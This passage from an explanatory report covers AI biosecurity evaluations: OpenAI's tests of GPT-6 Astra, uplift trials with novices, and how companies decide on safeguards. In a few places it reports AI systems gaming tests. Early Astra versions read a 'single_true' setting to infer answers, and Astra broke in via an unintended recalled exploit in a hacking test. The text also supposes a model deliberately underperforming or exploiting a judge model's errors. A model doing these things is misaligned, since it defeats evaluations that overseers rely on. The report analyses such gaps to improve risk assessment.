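| AAV capsid packaging | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | Not given |
| SHP2 protein function | R² | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Prediction error, lower is better | 9.40 | 11.35 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

The first test, developed by the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, concerns AAV, a virus that gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. The model is given 5,000 variants of the virus's protein shell, each with a measurement of how well it packages DNA, and predicts the measurements for 1,100 more. It can write and run Python code and search the web. Its score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true order of the variants, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 means the two are unrelated. Astra scored much higher than the 0.288 achieved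 by a simple method using a freely available protein model, but stayed below the threshold.

SHP2 is a well-studied human protein and no threat in itself. Velocity Bio, a company that makes measurement tools for drug discovery, supplied unpublished measurements of 411 versions of it, each with a single change. Astra saw about half of the results and predicted the rest. The score, R², compares the model's errors with the errors from guessing the average every time:

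R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

Astra's 0.40 means that it removed 40% of the squared error, and OpenAI's threshold is 60%.

For the coronavirus test, academic researchers provided unpublished measurements of how well the entry proteins of three bat coronaviruses work with receptor proteins from 35 mammals. They had used modified viruses that can't reproduce, and had introduced no new mutations. Of the four Critical tests, this one seems closest to a capability that would worry a biosecurity specialist, though OpenAI notes that it is less relevant to threats than the design problem it stands in for.

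In the last test, the model forecasts mutations as viruses that infect bacteria evolve alongside plasmids, small loops of DNA, for 30 days. At each checkpoint, it gives a probability to every mutation that could appear next. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the mutations that did appear, so a confident correct forecast scores near zero. The helpful-only Astra scored 12.58, missing the threshold of 9.40. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over mutations, Astra's score corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 290,000, roughly 24 times lower than the 1 in 12,000 needed to reach the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, did better than either version of Astra.

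Astra therefore missed all four thresholds, and it clearly beat GPT-5.6 Sol only on SHP2. The helpful-only version scored a little higher than the ordinary model on two tests and lower on one, so refusals probably weren't the reason Astra missed the thresholds.

The thresholds are less certain than the scores. OpenAI set the AAV threshold with guidance from experts inside and outside the company. It based the other three on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and also used a statistical baseline for the phage threshold. OpenAI calls all four preliminary and expects to change them. Unlike the High tests, these tests have no human score for comparison, and nobody has shown that a model would become dangerous at an R² of 0.60 rather than 0.50 or 0.70.

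OpenAI's argument from low scores is still sensible. Predicting the effect of a single change, with half the answers already supplied, is a much narrower task than designing something new, so a model that does poorly at the first will probably do poorly at the second. But this argument covers only part of the Critical threshold. A model can also reach Critical by completing the whole engineering cycle without people, and none of the four tests measures that.

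OpenAI also uses the High tests to decide which models need the Critical tests. It skipped the Critical tests for GPT-6 Luna, the least capable model of the family, because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test. That was probably safe for Luna, but the two kinds of test don't always rank models in the same order. For example, GPT-6 Sol scored below Astra on virology troubleshooting but slightly above it on AAV and coronavirus cell entry.

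### How tests stop working

A test is saturated when scores are so high that they no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. Ho and Berg found that most of the public multiple-choice tests in biology had rapidly become saturated by mid-2025. Models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023, but by mid-2025 they scored clearly above them. OpenAI thinks that two of its four High tests, the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated, and is considering retiring both. If it does, the remaining two will give conflicting results, since Astra is far above the threshold for virology and below the one for ProtocolQA.

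Astra's adjusted score on TroubleshootingBench is only 63%, which seems low for a test described as saturated. One possible explanation is that many of the remaining questions have answer keys that a competent scientist wouldn't match. The twelve experts' low scores are consistent with that explanation, but they could also mean that the test is very hard.

Contamination is a separate problem. If a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data, the model may be remembering rather than reasoning. In an OpenAI hacking test, Astra failed to exploit the intended software flaw, recalled a different one from a later year, and used that to break in. Using unpublished data guards against contamination, and all three of the new Critical tests do so. For SHP2, which has a large literature, OpenAI also left the well-studied variants out of the questions.

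Models can also exploit patterns in how people write questions. The second version of SecureBio's virology test, VCT-v2, is more resistant to such shortcuts. Astra scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on the new version, so shortcuts probably explain little of its result.

One of the two retired tests contained a clue to how many answers were correct. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins designed to bind to the same target actually did. There was always exactly one, but OpenAI didn't tell the model this, to make guessing harder. Some early versions of Astra inferred it from a setting in the test's software environment whose name included "single_true". Picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time, and the indicative threshold was only 30%.

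The final version of Astra scored 0.0% on this test, with or without refusals, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Astra's zero is hard to interpret because picking a candidate at random would score much higher. Astra may have named several candidates each time, or none, in which case the score would be weak evidence of what it knows about proteins.

In the other retired test, models designed DNA sequences to bind strongly to certain proteins. Astra's designs beat those of Ledidi, a free design program, in 11.27% of cases, far below the 90% threshold. But another AI model judged the designs, and no laboratory checked whether the DNA bound. OpenAI worried that a model could eventually get better at matching the judge's mistakes without getting better at biology.

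### Whether the tests measure weapons risk

Even if a test is fresh, uncontaminated and well run, a high score doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon. Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI companies had disclosed by June 2025 and concluded that the companies' tests gave no strong evidence that language models let amateurs develop biological weapons.

One objection to written tests is that they don't measure manual skill. Another is that they don't account for the need for a well-equipped laboratory, which virologists describe as expensive and hard to acquire without anyone noticing. Ho and Berg don't think these objections are decisive, because experts in synthetic virology don't seem to rate manual skill far above the other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

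They also complain that outsiders often can't tell what a test measured. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that people using only the internet scored 25% on a planning task, and that a fivefold improvement would indicate significant additional risk. Five times 25% is 125%, which is possible only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic hadn't stated the range. Keeping the questions secret can stop dangerous information from spreading, but publishing the range of possible scores wouldn't help an attacker. Four of the eight companies had published no information on biological testing.

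Defenders of these tests usually reply that developers need them only to rule out danger, not to prove it. Ho and Berg accept much of this argument. They argue that a model that does badly on the tests probably adds little risk, while one that does well may or may not be dangerous. They thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on the grounds that it could no longer rule out the danger.

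This reply fit the High tests a few years ago. The strongest models now pass most of them, so the tests can no longer rule out danger. Passing them never proved that a model was dangerous, so running them again on the next model will add little.

The reply matters more for Critical, because OpenAI still relies on low scores there. A low score is reassuring only if the testers brought out the model's full ability and an attacker would need the model to have the skill being tested. The second condition is doubtful, because an expert might leave the predictions to specialised biology software and use a language model to plan the project and interpret the results. Astra could greatly help that expert even with the same four scores.

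### Other developers and newer models

In mid-2025, Ho and Berg found large differences in how companies tested their models. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic reported ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and gave specific risk thresholds, while OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Google DeepMind's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro was less comprehensive than either. OpenAI has since added more evaluations and now attaches a number to each test, whereas Anthropic holds that nobody can specify the decisive tests in advance.

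Companies rarely run each other's private tests, so the Virology Capabilities Test is one of the few ways to compare their models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model scored about 61% on it, roughly three points above the September Astra, and shared the top of the chart with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model did better on some of SecureBio's other tests and worse on others, and SecureBio found no distinct jump in ability.

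OpenAI has kept the new Critical tests. The contents list of its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 30, 2026) includes all four, along with TroubleshootingBench. Mowshowitz noted that results on the High tests had fallen slightly for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November.

The November system card also describes new kinds of test, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes these descriptions at length. In Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. EUREKA-Bench tests whether the model can invent new computational methods for biology, and scores accuracy and novelty separately.

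A third test, by Sequitur Research, begins to cover the part of Critical that the four prediction tests leave out. GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work in an advanced, well-stocked facility, modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms, operating instruments and recovering from its own mistakes without further instructions. OpenAI has not yet set an indicative threshold for the test, so even a very good result would not count as a warning sign the way a high AAV score would.

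OpenAI also invited two leading pandemic scientists to try to get dangerous new ideas from a helpful-only GPT-6.2 Astra. They reported that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggled to combine known concepts into anything new. This is direct evidence about a skill that no automated test measures well. But the scientists were told to use short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, while the Critical threshold concerns help to experts, who would ask better questions.

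### The missing chemistry tests

All ten tests in the September system card are biological, although they inform a category called "Biological and Chemical". OpenAI uses the biological results in place of chemical ones at both the High and Critical levels.

Relying on biology tests to judge chemical risk is cautious at the High threshold. OpenAI already treats its strongest models as High for the whole category, so a chemistry test could only confirm that or suggest that the chemical safeguards are unnecessary. At the Critical threshold, biology tests alone could miss a problem, because a model's skill with proteins and evolving viruses may reveal little about its ability to design a new toxic chemical.

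WMDP includes 408 chemistry questions, and Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on them. But Ho and Berg compare WMDP's questions to a science quiz, and models had largely saturated the test by mid-2025. A useful chemistry test would need the features of OpenAI's better biological ones, such as unpublished procedures, realistic mistakes and a comparison with working chemists.

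## Controlled trials of help to people without expertise

Uplift depends on what a person can do with a model's answers, and automated tests measure only the answers. Researchers can measure uplift directly with a trial like those used to test new medicines. They recruit people without expertise in weapons and choose at random who gets a model and who has only ordinary internet search. Everyone attempts the same task. Experts grade the results without knowing who had the model, and the difference between the groups' scores is an estimate of the uplift.

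People who choose to use AI may already differ from people who don't, for example by being better at finding information. Random assignment spreads such differences across both groups, so a large gap in their results probably comes from the model. If the expert graders don't know who used AI, those who expect it to help can't favor its users.

Like the automated tests, these trials use a substitute for the dangerous task. In many of them, participants write a plan, which experts judge without testing it. A few have novices attempt harmless laboratory procedures that need similar skills.

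### Amazon's trial

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest planning trials so far. Researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tested an unreleased model separately on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear planning. They invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. After checking everyone's background, they had 527 participants, though the group sizes in the paper add up to 531.

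Participants in the biology part had to have completed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics, but not a degree in the life sciences. The chemistry part had equivalent limits. The radiological part required a course that dealt with radiation, while the nuclear part had no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science.

Gupta and colleagues set a minimum level of expertise because a person with no training couldn't act on a model's instructions. They set a maximum partly because, they argue, including more skilled people would inflate the measured uplift. That seems unlikely in a trial with a control group, because skilled people would end up in both groups and score well even without the model, which would shrink the difference. A better reason, which they also give, is that most frameworks are about people who couldn't manage alone. But Amazon's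 maximum was so low that its biology trial excluded biology graduates, who fit Anthropic's description of the people CB-1 is about.

The researchers divided the participants for each kind of weapon into three groups:

- The crossover group wrote plans without the model on day one and revised them with its help on day two.
- The control group wrote plans without the model and then stopped.
- The model-only group had the model from the start and also stopped after one day.

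Anyone without the model could use a search engine. The design separates help in creating a plan ("generative" uplift) from help in improving an existing one ("revisionist" uplift). The researchers measured generative uplift by comparing the model-only group's plans with all plans from people who had no model. They measured revisionist uplift by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with the same people's first-day plans.

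At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or policing graded each plan, and more graders joined when the scores were far apart. The graders rated, among other things, how accurate and complete each stage was and how likely it was to succeed.

Under Amazon's rule, uplift was "material" only if the improvement on at least one of the experts' measures met two conditions. It had to be statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that so large a gap would appear less than 5% of the time if the model made no difference. It also had to equal at least a tenth of the measure's range, or ten percentage points for a probability. Both conditions had to hold for creating plans and for revising them. The researchers also applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when there are many of them. Without it, checking 20 unrelated measures at the 5% level would produce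 about one false alarm on average.

| Domain | Crossover group | Control group | Model-only group | Model's help rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 47 | 45 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 45 | 45 | 49 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 43 | 42 | 35 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 45 | 44 | 46 | 26% | No |

The researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain, where they describe the result as slightly above the threshold. Amazon then trained the model further on the problems the researchers had found and updated its filters. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

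The chemical results suggest that the written tests developers run on models alone may overstate how much the models help people. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases, but the people who received it didn't produce materially better plans than people with a search engine. Good answers from a model may add little if the person could have found equally good ones elsewhere, or doesn't know what to do with them.

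"No material uplift" is a weaker finding than "no uplift". In the chemical domain, the model did help people revise the operational side of their plans, but the improvement didn't meet the full rule. In biology, the researchers compared 49 plans from the model-only group with 90 from people who had no model. By the usual approximation, groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which is fairly large. The Bonferroni correction makes differences harder to detect, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

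The comparison for revision has a separate weakness, because nobody revised a plan without the model. Most people would improve a plan given a second day to work on it, and the trial can't separate that improvement from the model's contribution. Requiring uplift in both comparisons protects against a resulting false alarm, but it also means that a model that was excellent at creating plans and no help in revising them would not count as giving material uplift.

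### Earlier planning trials

The first planning trials found little evidence that language models helped. According to Gupta and colleagues, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64), which means that if the models had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least this large in 64% of such studies.

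In 2024, OpenAI ran a larger trial with 50 experts and 50 students, comparing people who used GPT-4 and the web with people who used only the web. Gupta and colleagues summarise the result as at most mild uplift, none of it statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Anthropic also found no significant uplift that year in a three-group trial of Claude 3 with 30 participants.

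Anthropic's results changed with its next generations of models. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Participants with Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer errors serious enough to make a plan fail.

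Gupta and colleagues report that people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and those with Sonnet 4 1.70 times as high. Since the internet-only group averaged 25%, the Opus 4 group must have averaged about 63%. That is a large difference, but only about half of the fivefold improvement that Anthropic had named as a sign of significant additional risk. Each group had only eight to ten people, and Gupta and colleagues list no significance test for the result.

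Amazon's trial had far more participants than Anthropic's and found no material uplift in biology, but this doesn't refute Anthropic's result. The companies tested different models with different tasks and rubrics, and Amazon's participants had one day to write a plan from scratch, while Anthropic's had up to two. If both companies had used the same task and rule, readers could tell whether Claude was more helpful or Anthropic's test was easier to pass.

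### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 5% of novices can complete a task with the internet, and a model raises that to 15%. Tripling the success rate would matter a great deal if the task were part of making a weapon. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to detect the rise:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For this example:

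n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 137

A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 140, so the trial needs about 280 people in total.

With ten people in each group, the researchers should expect an average of 0.5 successes without the model and 1.5 with it. They would have less than a 1% chance of a statistically significant result. Although the model had tripled everyone's chances, the group with it would do no better than the group without it in more than a third of such trials, so a trial this small that finds no effect is only weak evidence that the model doesn't help.

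Small trials can also mislead when they find a difference. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a trial of Beam, a model that anyone can download. Ten novices with no scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan with Beam's help, and another ten used Kimi K3, a rival model. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But eight Kimi users and nine Beam users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average falls to about 1.1.

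Reflection acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant, but still calls it evidence of a slight relative safety advantage. The evidence is very weak, because one person accounts for nearly all of the difference. The trial also compared Beam's help only with Kimi's and had no internet-only group, so it couldn't measure how much Beam adds to what a novice could do without any model.

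Researchers can reduce the need for large groups by scoring work on a scale, as Amazon and Anthropic did, instead of recording only success or failure. A scale captures the difference between a bad plan and a slightly better one. But nobody knows how many points on a rubric correspond to a real increase in the chance of making a weapon.

Researchers also disagree about how strict the statistics should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims that AI causes an effect. That would raise the number of participants needed in the example from about 140 to about 230 per group. The stricter level makes sense for a scientist who wants to avoid publishing false discoveries, but it makes a trial more likely to miss a real effect, which is the worse mistake for a developer checking whether a model is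 dangerous. The guidelines also ask for confidence intervals, which are more useful for the developer because they show how large an effect the trial could not rule out.

Trials can detect large effects and can sometimes rule them out. But no realistic trial could detect the smallest uplift that might matter, such as the limit of 1 in 25,000 in the earlier illustration, so trials can't show that a model is safe by that standard.

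### From plans to laboratory work

A few trials have looked at how much a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back in the laboratory. In 2024, Anthropic ran one in which eight people attempted basic procedures. It found no evidence of uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic took their performance as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had assumed.

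*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make harmless bacteria produce a human protein over three days. One of the five people with only the internet finished on the first attempt, compared with three of the five who also had OpenAI's o1 model. If o1 made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

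The gap narrowed after a second attempt, by which point three of five participants had succeeded with the internet and four of five with o1. The researchers tested the samples and confirmed the protein for two people in the internet group and three in the o1 group. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, so participants would probably have succeeded less often alone.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger trial, which recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, that together stood in for making a virus from a known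 genetic sequence.

Participants received safety training but no scientific instruction, and they had to work out which supplies they needed. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous answers. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from.

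The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true ratio were 2.62 and the control group's rate were 6.6%, about 17% of people with models would succeed. The trial therefore couldn't rule out an increase about as large as the one in the sample-size example.

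Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and calculated that about 75 people per group would be enough. The success rate they observed was much lower. At that rate, the formula above gives about 320 people per group to detect even a doubling.

The other results favour the models slightly:

- In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% without them (p = 0.059). The people with models also finished about six days sooner.
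- People with models were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, the model users' steady lead on intermediate steps makes it unlikely that the models were useless. Models in mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help that was rarely enough for them to finish.

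Results on computer-based tasks from about the same time look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Average accuracy was about 5% with the internet and over 17% with models. They describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, above the average for virologists.

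Part of the difference between these results and Active Site's comes from what participants had to produce. Someone answering a written question can submit text the model wrote, and Zhang and colleagues found signs that many did. In a laboratory, the person has to understand the advice, carry it out and notice when something goes wrong. Hong and colleagues point out that experts usually write the test questions, while novices often don't know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Participants in both groups of their trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

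Models may help mainly by finding and combining information. In the one set of problems where Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, the advantage of having a model disappeared. People with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less certain.

The Active Site trial gives only mixed support to the idea that a lack of hands-on skill is what stops novices. Cell culture depends on careful technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. DNA assembly was much harder. Participants needed help with analysing sequences and choosing materials, and the models often got both wrong. Better models may stop making these mistakes, so the low completion rate may be due as much to the limits of the 2025 models as to the novices' lack of manual skill.

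### How volunteers differ from attackers

A volunteer has less at stake than someone determined to cause harm. Gupta and colleagues tried to reduce this difference by describing an imagined attacker whose point of view participants could take. They also told graders not to penalise brief notes, since a real attacker might have months to add the details. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and they attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. But it did not let them study the tasks at home, which a serious attacker would do.

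Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest basing a trial's size on how persistent the attacker would be. For an attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, they would start with at least 100 people in the group with the model, to catch successes that happen about once in 100 tries. This is only a rule of thumb, and the researchers doubt that formal significance tests suit this work, because people vary too much. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how they use the model. Such records can show why a model helps, but a developer still needs to estimate how much it helps.

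Unlike attackers, volunteers also get a safe, well-stocked laboratory for free and don't have to hide what they are doing. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they tested the tasks separately rather than as one project. It is therefore hard to tell whether the success rates in these trials are too high or too low for a real attacker.

The results also depend on how well people use the model. Everyone in the Active Site trial received four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. People who used the models more weren't clearly more successful at cell culture, so encouraging heavier use may not be enough.

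Zhang and colleagues found that models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, the models scored 49.2% alone and the novices scored 25.3%. Some of the low scores may therefore come from novices distrusting the models' correct answers. A trial with inexperienced users measures how much a model helps them today, and the same model may help more as people learn to use it.

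Developers who want to know the worst case should therefore recruit participants who are already good with AI, or train participants to use it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, drew on interviews with researchers experienced in controlled trials, most of whom agreed. The standard suggests training both the treatment and control groups, because training only the treatment group could teach its members some biology and exaggerate the model's effect. It also recommends reporting which models participants used and whether the safeguards were on.

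People in the control group may use AI anyway. Active Site blocked AI tools on both its network and its devices, yet four of the 76 people in its control group still reported occasional use. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions, but if many people in a control group used AI, the measured uplift would be too small.

### Results that arrive after the model is outdated

Careful trials take longer than the usual time between a company's model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the Active Site trial, and participants got access to it with about two weeks left. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. The strongest models of December 2026 are several generations newer than most of the models they tested.

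Negative results become outdated faster than positive ones. If a model from 2025 gave novices substantial help with planning, newer models probably do too. By contrast, the negative Active Site result is weak evidence about current models, because developers may have since fixed the errors that held participants back. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

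The trial still established how novices perform without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. METR (2026), a research organisation whose staff helped run the trial, argues that this baseline will make any larger effect in future trials easier to interpret. METR accepts that long trials won't fit into release schedules, and recommends running them separately, ideally every six months, to check whether people are still interpreting the quicker automated tests correctly. It thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled people to run the trials, rather than the cost.

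Romero-Severson and colleagues propose using large trials to find where AI helps people, then building automated tests of those moments to run on every new model. A developer could show a model a photograph of a failed experiment from an earlier trial and check whether its advice would have helped the participant fix the problem. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI assistance, and describe shared libraries of standard tasks as another emerging solution. Reusing the same tasks would make it easier to compare new models with old ones, but researchers would have to keep the answers out of the models' training data.

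The lack of trials with experts is a larger gap. Amazon, Active Site and Zhang and colleagues all recruited novices, so their results are little help in judging whether a model has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold or Anthropic's CB-2. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, which a trial of beginners can't detect. A trial of experts would be hard to design, because experts are scarce and the task would have to be difficult enough that they couldn't do it unaided. METR expects trials for many of the most serious threats to be substantially harder to run, and thinks researchers should start piloting designs for experts now.

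## How test results become a decision about a model

Test scores alone don't determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Someone has to weigh, for example, a new model's high virology score against a laboratory trial in which last year's models performed poorly, and then decide what to do about the new model. At OpenAI and Anthropic, one person inside the company normally makes the final decision.

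### Who decides

OpenAI runs its automated tests on every model covered by the Preparedness Framework before deploying it. OpenAI's staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which has three options:

- It can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend the corresponding safeguards.
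- It can find that the model has not crossed the threshold, if the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, and recommend no further action.
- It can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, tests by an outside organisation, or an attempt by experts to draw dangerous help out of the model.

OpenAI calls the finding a "holistic judgment" and doesn't say how many tests a model must pass to count as High. This lets the group discount a badly designed test, but it also means an outsider who knew every score couldn't predict the group's finding.

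The group only makes recommendations. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

The board can reverse the CEO's decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the framework doesn't require the committee to approve each release. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and the Foundation has also appointed Paul Christiano, who has worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. Unless the board steps in, the main internal critics of a release are people the CEO appointed and can decline to reappoint. Other employees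 can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, and can report suspected violations.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the decision. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and the officer then makes the "ultimate determination" about how the model changes the company's latest assessment of risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose part of its board, can request an outside review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and should do so for the next.

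Google DeepMind relies on committees to review its response to an early warning. The February 2025 version of its framework assigned this review to "appropriate" corporate bodies and listed the company's AGI Safety Council as one of several examples, so it is unclear which body makes the final decision.

### Acting before there is proof

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have added safeguards once they could no longer rule out that a model was dangerous. The simplest way to apply an if-then promise would be to wait until the evidence shows that a model is dangerous. Both standards lead to the same decision for a very weak model and for one that has plainly helped novices succeed. They lead to different decisions when a model does well on written tests but nobody knows whether a novice could use its answers.

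Most of the tests suit the second standard better because a high score doesn't establish that a model has reached a threshold, as OpenAI acknowledges in its Frontier Governance Framework. A company that wanted proof would need a test as slow as the Active Site laboratory trial. It would have to delay the model's release until the results came in or release it without the safeguards in the meantime.

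Anthropic took the precautionary approach with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had judged an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be well below the threshold for helping people with basic technical training. But that model had improved on some weapons-related tests, so Anthropic decided to put stronger protections, called ASL-3, on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to learn from running them.

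Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic still didn't conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It said that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 protections, that it was still studying the question, and that it might remove the protections if it found that Opus 4 didn't need them. It left Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, under the older safeguards.

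Anthropic's policy also required it to check whether Opus 4 needed the next level of protection, ASL-4. The company determined that the model did not, but it left open whether the model needed the level below.

OpenAI prepared for the same step that summer. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 18, 2025), OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach High. It acknowledged that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, but it didn't think it acceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It had already put early versions of those safeguards on o3, which it considered below High.

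A month later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that it was. The Frontier Governance Framework describes OpenAI doing this with models more generally, treating a model as having reached a new threshold when the company was "unable to rule out" that it had, even without direct evidence.

### How much a clear result proves

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it is hard to rule out danger. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. The tests miss a dangerous model 30% of the time and correctly clear a safe one 90% of the time. Among 1,000 such models, the results would be:

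| | Tests clear the model | Tests flag the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Safe | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is:

60 ÷ (60 + 720) ≈ 7.7%

If the test doesn't flag a model, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 20% to about 8%. That is useful to know, but few people would accept an 8% chance of danger when lives are at stake. A flag is also inconclusive, because 80 of the 220 flagged models are safe.

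To bring the remaining chance down to 1%, the tests would have to miss fewer than 4% of dangerous models. A second set of equally good tests would reduce the remaining chance to about 2.7%, but only if the two sets made their mistakes independently, which in practice they often wouldn't. If a model holds back on purpose, or if the testers are bad at drawing out its abilities, both sets could miss the danger for the same reason.

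Nobody knows the real numbers, because measuring how often the tests miss a dangerous model would require a set of models already known to be dangerous, and the 20% starting point is a matter of opinion. "Cannot rule out" therefore has no agreed numerical meaning. Two careful people could look at an 8% chance and disagree about whether the tests had ruled out danger for practical purposes.

### GPT-6 Astra

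In September 2026, OpenAI made this judgment for GPT-6 Astra at both of its biological and chemical thresholds. Astra had passed three of the four indicative thresholds for High. OpenAI suspected that two of those three tests were saturated, but it decided to treat the model as High "precautionarily". It added that laboratory studies of uplift might eventually change that conclusion.

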